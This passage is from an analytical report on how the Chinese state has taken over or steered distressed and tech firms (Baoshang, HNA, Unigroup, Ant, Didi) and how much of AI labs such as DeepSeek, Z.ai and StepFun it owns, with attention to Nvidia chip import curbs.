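Baoshang Bank, based in Inner Mongolia, was 89 percent owned by Tomorrow Holding, the conglomerate of the financier Xiao Jianhua. Between 2005 and 2019, Tomorrow borrowed 150 billion yuan from the bank through 209 shell companies, and all the loans went bad. Baoshang had 31.8 billion yuan of equity on paper when the state took it over. Inspectors found a shortfall of 220 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *How China Prevented a Local Bank Crisis From Snowballing* (2020).

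The People's Bank of China's *China Financial Stability Report 2020* (2020) explains that several attempts at a market rescue of Baoshang Bank failed before the state took it over. On 24 May 2019 the central bank and the banking regulator took control and asked China Construction Bank, a large state-owned lender, to run Baoshang's daily business. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that the move surprised even the banking regulator, which had been quietly advising Baoshang since 2017.

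The authorities guaranteed all personal deposits, as well as corporate deposits and interbank debts of up to 50 million yuan. They guaranteed larger claims only in part. An official quoted by Caixin (2019) said that covering everyone would encourage financial institutions to chase high interest without checking the risk. Large creditors recovered about 90 percent of what they were owed and lost about 30 billion yuan in total. The central bank estimated that they would have recovered less than 60 percent without the state's help, which took about 170 billion yuan of public funds.

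Mengshang Bank, founded in April 2020, took over Baoshang's business in Inner Mongolia. The national deposit insurance fund holds 27.5 percent of Mengshang, and most of the other shareholders are local governments and state-owned companies. Huishang Bank, from Anhui province, took Baoshang's branches in Beijing and three other cities. In August 2020 the central bank announced that Baoshang would file for bankruptcy and that the process would liquidate the original shareholders' equity. Xiao, in custody since 2017, received a 13-year sentence in 2022.

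Regulators took over nine other financial companies linked to Tomorrow in July 2020. They had spent almost three years ordering the conglomerate to sell risky assets and recover the missing money, and suspected it of moving assets between subsidiaries instead. In finance, at least, officials tried instructions first and took companies over when those failed.

### HNA

HNA's main business was an airline, so neither financial takeover law applied to the group as a whole. Its debt crisis began in late 2017, after about $50 billion of acquisitions worldwide. In February 2020 the government of Hainan, its home province, set up a working group to deal with the debts. HNA said it had asked for this help. Gu Gang, an official appointed by the local government, became HNA's Party secretary. He had far more power than most Party secretaries in private firms, because the province backed him and the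 company could not pay its debts.

The provincial high court opened HNA's reorganisation a year later, in February 2021. The next month it let the administrators treat 321 HNA companies as one because their finances were so entangled. More than 60,000 creditors filed claims of over 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s HNA Picks Fangda as Strategic Investor in Hainan Airlines*.

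The airline went to a private conglomerate, Liaoning Fangda, which works in steel, carbon and pharmaceuticals and beat Fosun and the parent of Juneyao Airlines. Fangda put in 41 billion yuan, of which 38 billion went into the main airline business and 3 billion into a fund to cover risks. According to EY, a consultancy that worked on the case, the airports went to the state-owned Hainan Development Holdings.

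Police arrested HNA's founder, Chen Feng, and its chief executive, Adam Tan, in September 2021. The court gave its final ruling on 31 October, and Fangda took charge of Hainan Airlines on 8 December. *Hainan Airlines core biz transferred to investor* (Zhu, 2021) reports that Gu then stepped down as Party secretary.

### Tsinghua Unigroup

Unigroup is the closest of the four to an AI lab because its subsidiaries design chips, but it was never fully private. Tsinghua University, a state institution, owned 51 percent through a holding company. The other 49 percent belonged to a company controlled by Zhao Weiguo, a real-estate investor who had run the group since 2009. Unigroup had borrowed heavily to buy chip companies and to expand into finance, energy and education, and it defaulted on bonds in late 2020.

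A Beijing court opened a reorganisation of Unigroup in July 2021. That December, a consortium led by the investment firms Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital beat Alibaba to become its new investor, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Investors Beat Out Alibaba for Unigroup* (2021). eeNews Europe reports that people often see the two firms as instruments of China's chip policy.

Zhao opposed the deal, which would cancel all existing shares, including the university's. China Economic Review reported that his company then voted for the plan, as did creditors holding more than 90 percent of the claims. He may have accepted that his shares were worthless or come under pressure. His opposition might not have blocked the plan anyway, because a court can approve a reorganisation over shareholders' objections.

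The buyers had paid in the full 60 billion yuan by April 2022. In July their holding company, Zhiguangxin, took full ownership of Unigroup, and Wise Road's Li Bin replaced Zhao as chairman, according to Caixin (2022). In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other offences.

Despite the Chinese ruling, the liquidators of an offshore subsidiary that had issued $2 billion of bonds had to negotiate a separate restructuring under foreign law, according to their law firm, White & Case.

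### The four cases compared

| | Anbang | Baoshang | HNA | Unigroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Policies it could not repay, and fraud | Bad loans to its main owner | Debts from acquisitions | Bond defaults |
| Legal basis | Insurance Law | Commercial Bank Law, then bankruptcy | Provincial working group, then bankruptcy law | Bankruptcy law |
| Who took charge | Insurance regulator | Central bank and banking regulator | Provincial officials, then court-appointed administrators | Court-appointed administrators |
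| Time taken | 24 months | 11 months to a successor bank | About 21 months | 12 months |
| Old shareholders | Left with under 2% | Lost everything | Lost control | Lost everything |
| Creditors | Old policies paid as due, others extended | Large ones lost about 10% | Over 60,000 with claims, many repaid in trust units | Small secured claims repaid in full |
| Founder or main owner | 18 years in prison | 13 years in prison | Arrested | Suspended death sentence |
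| New owner | State insurance fund, planning to sell most of its stake | Mostly state bodies | Private buyer (airline), state company (airports) | State-backed consortium |

Each time is measured from the takeover, or from when the court opened the case, to the end of the takeover or the handover to new owners. HNA's starts with the working group instead. Its case took about ten months from when the court opened it.

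### Who chose the managers and the buyers?

Officials or their appointees took charge in all four cases, but they had less control over who bought the businesses. The central bank approached China's five biggest banks, all state-controlled, about a majority stake in Baoshang's successor. They showed little interest because they doubted the quality of the assets. China Construction Bank, which was already running Baoshang, ended up with about 5 percent. The authorities also tried twice to sell Anbang's stake in a Chengdu bank and found no buyer the first time. If state-controlled banks can avoid buying a troubled lender, the state would probably find it hard to make a company put real effort into a lab it did not want.

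The state did not always want to own these groups. It let a private steelmaker take over HNA's airline. But a state-backed consortium beat Alibaba in the bidding for Unigroup, whose chips mattered more to national policy. That result fits the idea that officials chose the winner, but does not prove it. The consortium might have offered creditors a better deal, and by late 2021 Alibaba was under pressure from regulators.

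### Did the staff stay?

The businesses kept running. Dajia's property insurance unit had positive operating cash flow in 2019, according to Bloomberg's *China Releases Once High-Flying Anbang From State Custody* (2020). HNA's airline kept flying, and Baoshang's successors served its customers. Most ordinary staff must therefore have stayed, although this evidence is indirect and does little to show whether the best of them left.

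Senior people fared worse. Unigroup got new directors, new supervisors and a new general manager. Baoshang's senior executives earned an average of 5 million yuan a year between 2016 and 2018. After the takeover, regulators punished some of them and cut the pay of others. That made sense at a bank where managers had helped hide the losses, but a similar pay cut at an AI lab would give researchers a reason to leave.

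The companies also depended less on particular people than a lab does. An insurer can sell new policies under new managers, and an airline keeps its aircraft when a pilot resigns. Unigroup's engineers worked in subsidiaries that design phone chips and make network equipment, so the group's new owner could leave their teams alone. A new owner would find that harder at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, where the founder still runs the company.

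### Would this work on a solvent AI lab?

The finance laws don't cover AI labs, but officials also have takeover powers in some other industries. The construction ministry's 2004 measures on municipal concessions let local authorities temporarily take over water, gas, heating and public transport services when the operator breaches its obligations or the public interest is in danger. But that power depends on a concession, a contract in which the government has a private company run a public service, and AI labs don't hold one. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service but not replace a company's managers. No known statute authorizes the state to take over AI or internet companies.

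Bankruptcy law covers AI labs, and it can apply to a company whose accounts still look healthy. At the end of June 2020, Unigroup reported assets of 296.6 billion yuan and liabilities of 202.9 billion, but it defaulted within months because it lacked the cash to pay its debts. A lab that relied on loans or rented computing power could default in the same way if its funding ran out, and a state-owned bank or cloud company that it owed money could then petition for its bankruptcy. Nobody has grounds to file a petition against a lab that raised its money by selling shares and pays its bills, even if it makes large losses.

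Beijing could try to cause the cash shortage, for example by holding up a lab's share listing or its product approvals. This would take months, warn the lab's researchers, and damage the business the state wanted to acquire.

Misconduct alone is a weaker basis for a takeover. Even under the Insurance Law, illegal acts justify one only if they threaten the company's solvency. Prosecutors could charge a lab's founder, and a court could confiscate shares that it found to be proceeds of crime, but officials must keep the founder's property separate from the company's. The threat of prosecution might be more useful to Beijing than a conviction, because a frightened founder might agree to sell. Such a forced sale would not require any of the laws used in the four cases. Regulators pressured Ant, a solvent company, into restructuring without taking it over.

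Even among banks, the state's response depends on solvency. According to the People's Bank of China's report, a bank whose assets cover its debts should stay open if possible while the authorities repair it, and an insolvent one should in principle leave the market. In 2019 Jinzhou Bank, in north-eastern China, faced a run by other financial institutions. A state-backed asset company bought 150 billion yuan of its bad assets and, with a company owned by the province, paid 12.1 billion yuan for new shares. The state gained a large stake without a formal takeover because the bank needed the money. DeepSeek doesn't need a rescue like this, since many investors want to buy shares in it.

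The time a takeover requires is another problem. Unigroup's court case took 12 months, and HNA's took longer if the provincial working group's year there is counted. Moonshot usually leaves about half a year between big model launches, so a lab could miss two launches in that time. Part of Anbang's two years went on untangling fraud, which would not be necessary at an honest lab. But new managers would still have to learn which people, code and computing contracts the lab depended on, and they would need help from the staff they had just taken over.

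## How does Beijing steer technology firms without taking them over?

Officials took control of Anbang and HNA when those companies were in financial trouble. Beijing steers solvent companies by controlling things they need, such as licences, customers and imported equipment. It used this control to make Ant Group rebuild its lending business and, in January 2026, to stop AI companies from buying the Nvidia chips they wanted. There is much less evidence that this control can improve an AI lab's research.

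### The tools

Beijing's most ordinary tool is licensing. A payments company needs a licence from the central bank, and a chatbot needs clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. Officials rarely have to revoke a licence, because leaving an application unanswered can harm a company as much.

A summons (*yuetan*) is a meeting at which officials tell executives what they must fix. The Cybersecurity Law authorises these meetings when provincial or higher authorities find serious security risks. Regulators often announce them, which also warns investors.

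Regulators can impose large fines. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China, for abusing its market power. The legal maximum is 10 percent.

In a cybersecurity review, an office under the CAC examines whether a company's equipment purchases or handling of data put national security at risk. It can stop the company from signing up new users during the review. Since February 2022, internet platforms that hold personal information on more than a million users have needed a review before listing abroad.

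Window guidance got its name from central banking, where officials told commercial banks how much to lend. It suits officials because they can change or deny an instruction they never wrote down, but the company has to guess how firm the instruction is.

Regulators used these tools on only some firms. MacroPolo (2021) found that 62 of the 238 technology firms among China's 500 largest private companies had faced fines, forced restructuring, bans or similar measures in the past year.

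### Ant Group

Ant runs the payment app Alipay. By mid-2020 consumers and small businesses owed about 2.15 trillion yuan on loans made through it. Ant found the borrowers and judged their credit, but banks and investors supplied about 98 percent of the money. Ant planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise more than $34 billion, which would have been a world record for a stock listing.

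On 2 November four financial regulators summoned Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, and its two top executives. The same day, the authorities published draft rules that would require an online lender to fund at least 30 percent of any loan it made jointly with a bank. If that had applied to all the loans, Ant would have had to fund about 645 billion yuan of them instead of about 43 billion. The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing the next day, citing the meeting and the changing rules.

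Regulators summoned Ant again in December 2020 and April 2021 and published their demands. Ant agreed to stop using Alipay to push its credit products unfairly. It also agreed to apply to become a financial holding company, which would put the whole group under central bank supervision. In June 2021 a new consumer finance company, half owned by Ant, opened to take over the lending, and it has to hold capital against its loans. When it later raised its capital from 8 billion to 18.5 billion yuan, a company owned by the city of Hangzhou bought a 10 percent stake.

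On 7 January 2023 Ant announced that Ma's share of the votes would fall from just over 53 percent to 6.2 percent. He kept his economic interest, and no single shareholder now controls Ant. No regulator publicly ordered the change. Unnamed sources had told the Wall Street Journal in July 2022 that the authorities did not demand it but gave it their blessing. Ant was still under pressure, because it needed the holding-company licence and applicants must show who controls them. The change of control also ruled out a Shanghai listing for at least two years, which makes it less likely that the change was purely voluntary.

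In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its affiliates 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), including confiscated income, and announced a return to "normalised supervision" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). Ant had once earned 9.6 billion yuan in a single quarter (Fortune, 2023). The central bank also ordered Ant to close Xianghubao, a scheme in which users shared each other's medical costs (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada), but Ant had already closed it in 2021 (Insurance Journal, *China Ends Ant Group's Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M*, 2023).

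The day after the fine, Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, down from about $315 billion at the planned listing. That $236 billion loss is 240 times the fine, although a general fall in Chinese technology shares explains some of it.

The summonses, the demands and the fine are on the official record. The claim that Xi personally stopped the listing comes from unnamed officials quoted by The Wall Street Journal in November 2020.

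### Didi

Didi's case shows the risk of treating guidance as optional. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the CAC had suggested Didi delay its New York listing and check its network security first. Didi listed anyway on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from registering new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app.

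Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. The next month the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and in January 2023 let it register new users again. The review and the fine are official, but reports that regulators asked Didi to delist rest on unnamed sources. When the CAC opened its review in July 2021, the review rules dealt with equipment purchases by operators of critical infrastructure. The rule on foreign listings, which gave Beijing a clearer legal basis, came seven months later.

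### A plan, or a swing from lax to harsh?

Regulators stopped Ant's listing only weeks after clearing it. In *Agility Over Stability*, the legal scholar Zhang (2022) attributes such reversals to a hierarchy in which top leaders hold the power but chronically lack information. Leaders favoured the internet platforms, the companies lobbied hard and regulators were slow to act, so enforcement came late. When a crisis loomed, the leaders reacted sharply and the agencies followed.

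Agencies also have their own reasons to go too far. The market regulator, founded in 2018, used competition law to raise its profile and get more money, according to The Wire China (2023). In another interview with The Wire China, an expert on the campaign blamed the overreach partly on Chinese companies, which are unusually willing to cooperate and so offer officials little resistance.

Other writers think the crackdown was planned. The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* argues that it was not a sudden whim of Xi's, because work on the personal data law began in 2018 and the State Council published a document on platform abuses in 2019. Fortune (2021) notes that the five-year plan released in spring 2021 listed the platform economy and after-school tutoring among the sectors to regulate. Creemers (2023), in *The Great Rectification*, identifies six policy goals, including control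 of content and of risks to the wider economy. Trey McArver, an analyst interviewed by Tech Monitor, took a position between the two views and described several crackdowns running in parallel.

The planning evidence is good on which problems officials wanted to fix, but weaker on when and how forcefully they acted. A government carrying out a settled plan against Ant would probably not have approved its record listing in October and stopped it in November, and the five-year plan came out months later. Zhang's account explains the reversal better.

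Zhang's theory also suggests that AI companies should not count on their present treatment lasting. She told The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that regulation in China moves through repeated cycles of easing and tightening, and she has described the approach to AI as lax in order to help Chinese firms compete. If she is right, a serious AI accident could quickly bring a harsh response, and a foreign partner in a joint project would have little warning.

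### Telling AI companies which chips to buy

The chip instructions are the clearest recent use of window guidance on AI companies. On 31 July 2025 the CAC publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. While reviewing the chips, the authorities urged AI companies to buy Chinese ones, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. Fortune (2025) links the restrictions to US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's remark that America did not sell China even its "third-best" chips.

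The more powerful H200 followed after Washington agreed in December 2025 to allow its sale. The table's account of each instruction comes from press reports citing unnamed people.

| Date | What officials reportedly told companies |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Avoid the H20 |
| Early January 2026 | Pause orders for the H200 |
| Mid-January 2026 | Buy the H200 only when necessary |
| July 2026 | Apply to buy, stating how many and why |

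The January instructions became stricter over about a week. At first Beijing wanted to stop companies from stockpiling chips before it had decided on a policy, according to CNA's *China asks tech firms to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chips*. Officials then summoned the companies and told customs agents not to let the chips in. They gave no reasons and did not say whether the ban was permanent, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. Companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or roughly $54 billion in total, though Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. Officials also considered requiring buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). The article suggests that they may have deliberately left "necessary"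 undefined so that they could loosen the rule later.

Beijing loosened its restrictions on buying Nvidia H200 chips in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) put the likely total below 200,000 chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as a temporary fix for a shortage of training chips, and thought Beijing was still aiming for self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under import licences in August, but each had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

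By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The 600,000 figure needs some caution because those chips would cost about $16 billion at January's price, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of sales of the H200 and related licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and none early in the year. Some of the stock may still belong to Nvidia or have arrived by other routes.

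Most on-record statements come from the American side. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei* reports that Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that no H200s had reached China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, confirmed on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips there. Neither statement shows what Chinese officials told anyone, and American licence conditions also slowed the trade. Still, the sources agree that Beijing was holding back chips Washington had cleared, and no ministry has denied it.

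The instructions changed what companies could buy more than what they wanted to buy. CNA reports that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, and that some chips arrived through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia card, worth over $35 billion at list price.

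### DeepSeek and Huawei's processors

Officials went further with DeepSeek, reportedly encouraging it to switch from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend processors after it released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend, but could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, used Ascend for inference (running a finished model for users), and missed a launch planned for May.

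This account comes from the Financial Times, which relied on three unnamed people, according to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025). The Wall Street Journal, also citing insiders, later reported that DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, found the results too weak, and used allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training (The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*). Reports from two newspapers make the failure fairly credible. The nature of the official encouragement is less certain, since no published document shows whether DeepSeek could have declined.

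Running models on Huawei chips has gone much better. DeepSeek announced that the model it released in April 2026 could run on them, although two industry sources told The New York Times that it had trained the model on Nvidia chips. Later in 2026 it published the software it uses to serve users from Huawei's Ascend chips, which Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* describes as already handling heavy traffic. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in the story, but other developers can test the code.

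DeepSeek may train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. A Chinese newspaper reported the plan, citing industry sources (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026), and the likely date is 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). Huawei engineers reportedly work in DeepSeek's offices and use its suggestions in their chip designs, according to Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026). The same article notes that the published component tests do not show how well the chips would train a full model.

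### Fast obedience, uncertain research

Officials can block a listing or an app within days, as they did with Ant and Didi. Concessions take longer when the company has to rebuild a business. Ant, for example, needed more than two and a half years to satisfy its regulators. Changing which chips firms buy falls in between, because officials can block imports at once but cannot supply an equally good Chinese chip.

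None of these cases shows officials getting better research by ordering it. The R2 attempt comes closest to a test, and it reportedly led to a delay. It is an imperfect test because the problem seems to have been the chips rather than the researchers. DeepSeek could still train V5 successfully on Ascend, but it would be hard to credit the government's instruction, because American export controls give DeepSeek its own reason to make Huawei's chips work.

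Zhang told Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…* that the platform campaign had produced few, if any, positive outcomes and seemed to have entrenched the big companies instead of bringing in new ones. On this evidence, Beijing could probably get a lab to sign up to a joint project within weeks, but could not count on the lab to do good research.

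## How much of China's AI labs does the state own?

If the state owned the labs, Beijing could use its shareholder votes to bring them into a joint project instead of relying on licences and informal instructions. DeepSeek has the best public ownership records of the unlisted labs. State-linked investors own about 5 percent of it but have less than half a percent of the votes, because nearly all of them invested through partnerships managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng. City governments have also invested in Z.ai and StepFun, a Shanghai lab, where the same money bought a larger stake.

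### DeepSeek's first outside investors

High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, funded DeepSeek for years. In 2026 DeepSeek sought outside investment to pay for computing power and better staff benefits, according to AsiaOne. Liang increased his own stake before letting in outside investors. In April the company raised its registered capital (the nominal sum usually used to calculate owners' shares in Chinese companies) from 10 million to 15 million yuan, and his direct holding rose from 1 to 34 percent. Including his indirect holdings, he then had 84.29 percent of the economic interest and all of the votes, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.

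DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June and raised about 51 billion yuan. Its founder, Liang, put in about 20 billion himself, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Tencent invested 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. People in the industry had expected the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, to lead the round instead.

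Most of the new investors have no votes because they put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, not into DeepSeek itself. They got priority access to financial information and to later rounds, and accepted a five-year lock-up. DeepSeek also checked who stood behind each fund. HK01's *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權*, which relays unnamed sources from the American outlet The Information, reports one exception. The National AI Industry Investment Fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly, with votes and without the five-year lock-up. The state set up this fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, nearly all of it from the third phase of the Big Fund.

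Registry records support the main points. After the round, the national AI fund held 0.28 percent of DeepSeek in its own name and the investors' partnership held 8.52 percent, according to 東方財富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The fund reportedly paid about 980 million yuan, which implies a value of 350 billion yuan for the company. The private fund's 2.9 billion yuan purchase in the same round implies almost exactly the same value. Both figures are well below the 400 billion that one of Jiang's sources gave.

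The state's reported 2 percent share of this round counts Liang's 20 billion. Without his money, the state supplied about 3 percent. According to the records, the national AI fund and the partnership also received all the new shares registered in July, and the listed partners, who do not include Liang, account for nearly the whole partnership. Liang's 20 billion therefore bought none of those shares, though it may have paid for shares he already held.

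### The second round

DeepSeek planned to raise about 50 billion yuan in its second round but doubled the target partway through, partly because chips had become more expensive. During the four months of fundraising, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). By the end of October DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15.8 billion, from nearly 30 investors.

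State investors supplied about 27 percent of that money, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Most Chinese reports repeat the figure without checking it. DeepSeek has published no details of the round, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports. But the investors again paid into a partnership managed by a company that Liang controls, and the registry lists each partner's share.

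According to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), China Mobile and CITIC Securities each hold 7.65 percent of the partnership, and a fund linked to the insurer China Life holds 4.78 percent. China Telecom holds 2.87 percent, two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC hold 1.91 percent between them, and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC holds 1.60 percent. Together they hold 26.5 percent.

The national AI fund is not on the list, but it seems to have invested directly again. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3.471 million yuan, of which the partnership took 3.439 million. The remainder is 0.16 percent of the company, worth about 1 billion yuan at the price of the round, which matches the sum the fund reportedly invested. Adding it brings the state's share of the round to 27 percent, which supports The Information's figure.

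The answer still depends on who counts as the state. China Mobile and CITIC Securities are listed companies with many private shareholders, while some of the private funds contain state money. For example, Zijin Mining, whose largest shareholder is a Fujian county government's company, backed the fund that the investment firm Monolith raised for DeepSeek. Several state banks also have small indirect holdings in DeepSeek through the National Green Development Fund, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

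The valuation is less certain than the state's share. Most reports put it at 615.5 billion yuan including the new money, while 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) gives 607.8 billion. The new shares are 17.4 percent of the company, so if they cost 105.5 billion, the company is worth about 605 billion. That fits the valuation of about 500 billion that DeepSeek was seeking in July, if that figure excluded the new money.

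### Money, shares and votes

The state's 27 percent is a share of the money raised in one round, not of DeepSeek as a whole. That round sold 17.4 percent of the company, so the state's part of it comes to 4.7 percent of DeepSeek. The national AI fund also holds a stake from the first round, which the new shares diluted to about 0.23 percent, bringing the state's total to about 5 percent.

| | State-linked investors | Liang Wenfeng |
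|---|---|---|
| Money in the second round | 27% | Almost none |
| Money in both rounds | 18.8% | 12.8% |
| Shares in the company | About 5% | 67.4% |
| Votes | About 0.4% | About 99.6% |

The combined figures for both rounds come from 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*. Liang's shareholding comes from IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). 聯合早報's *DeepSeek梁文鋒身家飆至550億美元 成世界最富有AI模型創造者* puts his stake before the second round at 81.65 percent. The last row is an estimate. It assumes that each share carries one vote and that Liang still controls the older partnership, as he did in April. He and others hold their shares through that partnership.

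China Mobile has an economic stake in DeepSeek but no vote at its shareholder meetings. It put about 8 billion yuan into the partnership for a 7.65 percent share, and the partnership owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek, so China Mobile's economic stake is about 1.3 percent. The partnership is the shareholder, and its managing partner votes on its behalf. Liang owns 99 percent of the managing partner, which holds only 0.0001 percent of the partnership's capital. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) confirms that the second-round investors have no votes.

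The state investors could not easily replace the manager either. Under China's Partnership Enterprise Law, limited partners may not run the partnership's affairs, and expelling a partner requires the agreement of all the others and grounds such as gross negligence. The partnership agreement is not public and might set easier terms. But the state investors hold little more than a quarter of the capital, so they would still need Tencent, CATL and the other investors to side with them.

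The national AI fund is in a better position because it is a shareholder of DeepSeek itself. Chinese company law lets any shareholder in a limited company read its board resolutions and ask to inspect its accounting books. This access probably matters more to Beijing than 0.4 percent of the votes. The fund's stake is about the size of a special management share, but no report says that it came with a board seat or a veto. DeepSeek's articles of association would show whether it did, but they are not public.

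### Who needed whom?

Investors wanted more of DeepSeek than Liang was selling, so they had little power to change the terms. A person close to the second round told 杨 that some investors asked for better conditions and were nearly always told there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek turned away at least one investor that several funds wanted to bring in. One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through the kind of structure the deal used.

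These accounts are anonymous, and people selling a popular deal like to describe it as hard to get into. But the registry supports the accounts, since even China Mobile, the country's largest telecoms operator, invested through the partnership. Only the national AI fund's investment, roughly 2 billion yuan over the two rounds, seems to have bought the state voting rights.

Beijing may never have asked for more. Officials can already block much of what a lab wants to do, and they may prefer to leave a successful founder in charge. The evidence doesn't show whether the state failed to get control or didn't want it. Either way, Beijing could not use these shares to vote DeepSeek into a joint project against Liang's wishes.

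Buying control of DeepSeek would be expensive. The whole company is valued at about 605 billion yuan, and Liang's stake alone is worth around 408 billion, almost seven times the national AI fund's entire capital. Liang would also have to agree to sell. According to one of Jiang's sources, he told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek was interested only in work that made its models more intelligent.

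State investors have some informal influence, though. China Mobile and China Telecom run large data centres and could become important suppliers or customers. CITIC Securities is both an investor in DeepSeek and the bank it hired to prepare its Shanghai listing (Khaleej Times, *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding*, 2026). But threatening to withdraw gives a single investor little leverage over a founder who can choose among thirty.

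### What a Shanghai listing could change

DeepSeek plans to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. As of July, it aimed to file by the end of the year. A listing would end the first-round lock-up early and let state funds buy DeepSeek shares with voting rights on the open market.

If DeepSeek issued new shares equal to 10 percent of the enlarged company, and the two investors' partnerships later handed their shares over to their members, Liang and the older partnership would together have about 68 percent of the votes. A merger or a change to the articles of association requires two-thirds, so a slightly larger share issue would leave him unable to decide such matters alone. He could prevent this by taking shares with extra votes, which the STAR Market allows.

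Even then, the state would be far from having control, because its present holding would shrink to about 4.5 percent. The investors who gained votes would mostly be private companies such as Tencent, although Tencent has reasons to stay on good terms with Beijing.

### State money in the other labs

Z.ai took state money earlier, and took more relative to its size. In March 2025 investment companies owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu together committed more than 1.8 billion yuan. In July two state-owned companies from Shanghai's Pudong district added another billion yuan. Z.ai was then worth somewhat more than 20 billion yuan, so the March money alone could have bought 8 or 9 percent of it, compared with 0.3 percent of DeepSeek today.

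The city investors probably have little beyond ordinary voting rights. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the exchange generally requires companies to cancel early investors' special rights when they list. Several cities invested separately, and their aims differ because each wants offices, jobs and data centres on its own territory. Beijing could tell them all how to vote, but together they would still hold only a minority of the votes.

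StepFun relies more heavily on its home city. Shanghai's state-owned capital investment company joined its December 2024 funding round. In January 2026 StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan from a group that included other Shanghai state funds, China Life's private-equity arm, and state investors from Wuxi and Xiamen. Tencent and private venture funds also invested. StepFun has not published the shareholder agreements, so the state investors' voting rights are unknown.

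Moonshot AI raised most of its money from private investors. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 percent, and later rounds will have diluted that stake. Moonshot's parent is registered offshore, where the public cannot look up shareholders as it can in mainland China, so a small state holding would be harder to find than at DeepSeek. MiniMax's best-known early backers were also private companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and the games company miHoYo. The most important documented state holding at ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent is the 1 percent special management share in a subsidiary.

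All the known state stakes in these start-ups are minority stakes. They are likely to grow, because the labs need more money for chips and Washington restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. State-linked companies' share of a DeepSeek funding round rose from 2 to 27 percent, which shows how quickly they can supply that money.

### What state capital does to companies

The best evidence on whether private firms want the government as an investor comes from a field experiment. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2024) reports a survey, run with a leading service provider to China's venture capital and private equity industry, of both fund managers, who choose which companies to back, and the investors who give them money. The respondents together accounted for nearly $1 trillion in assets.

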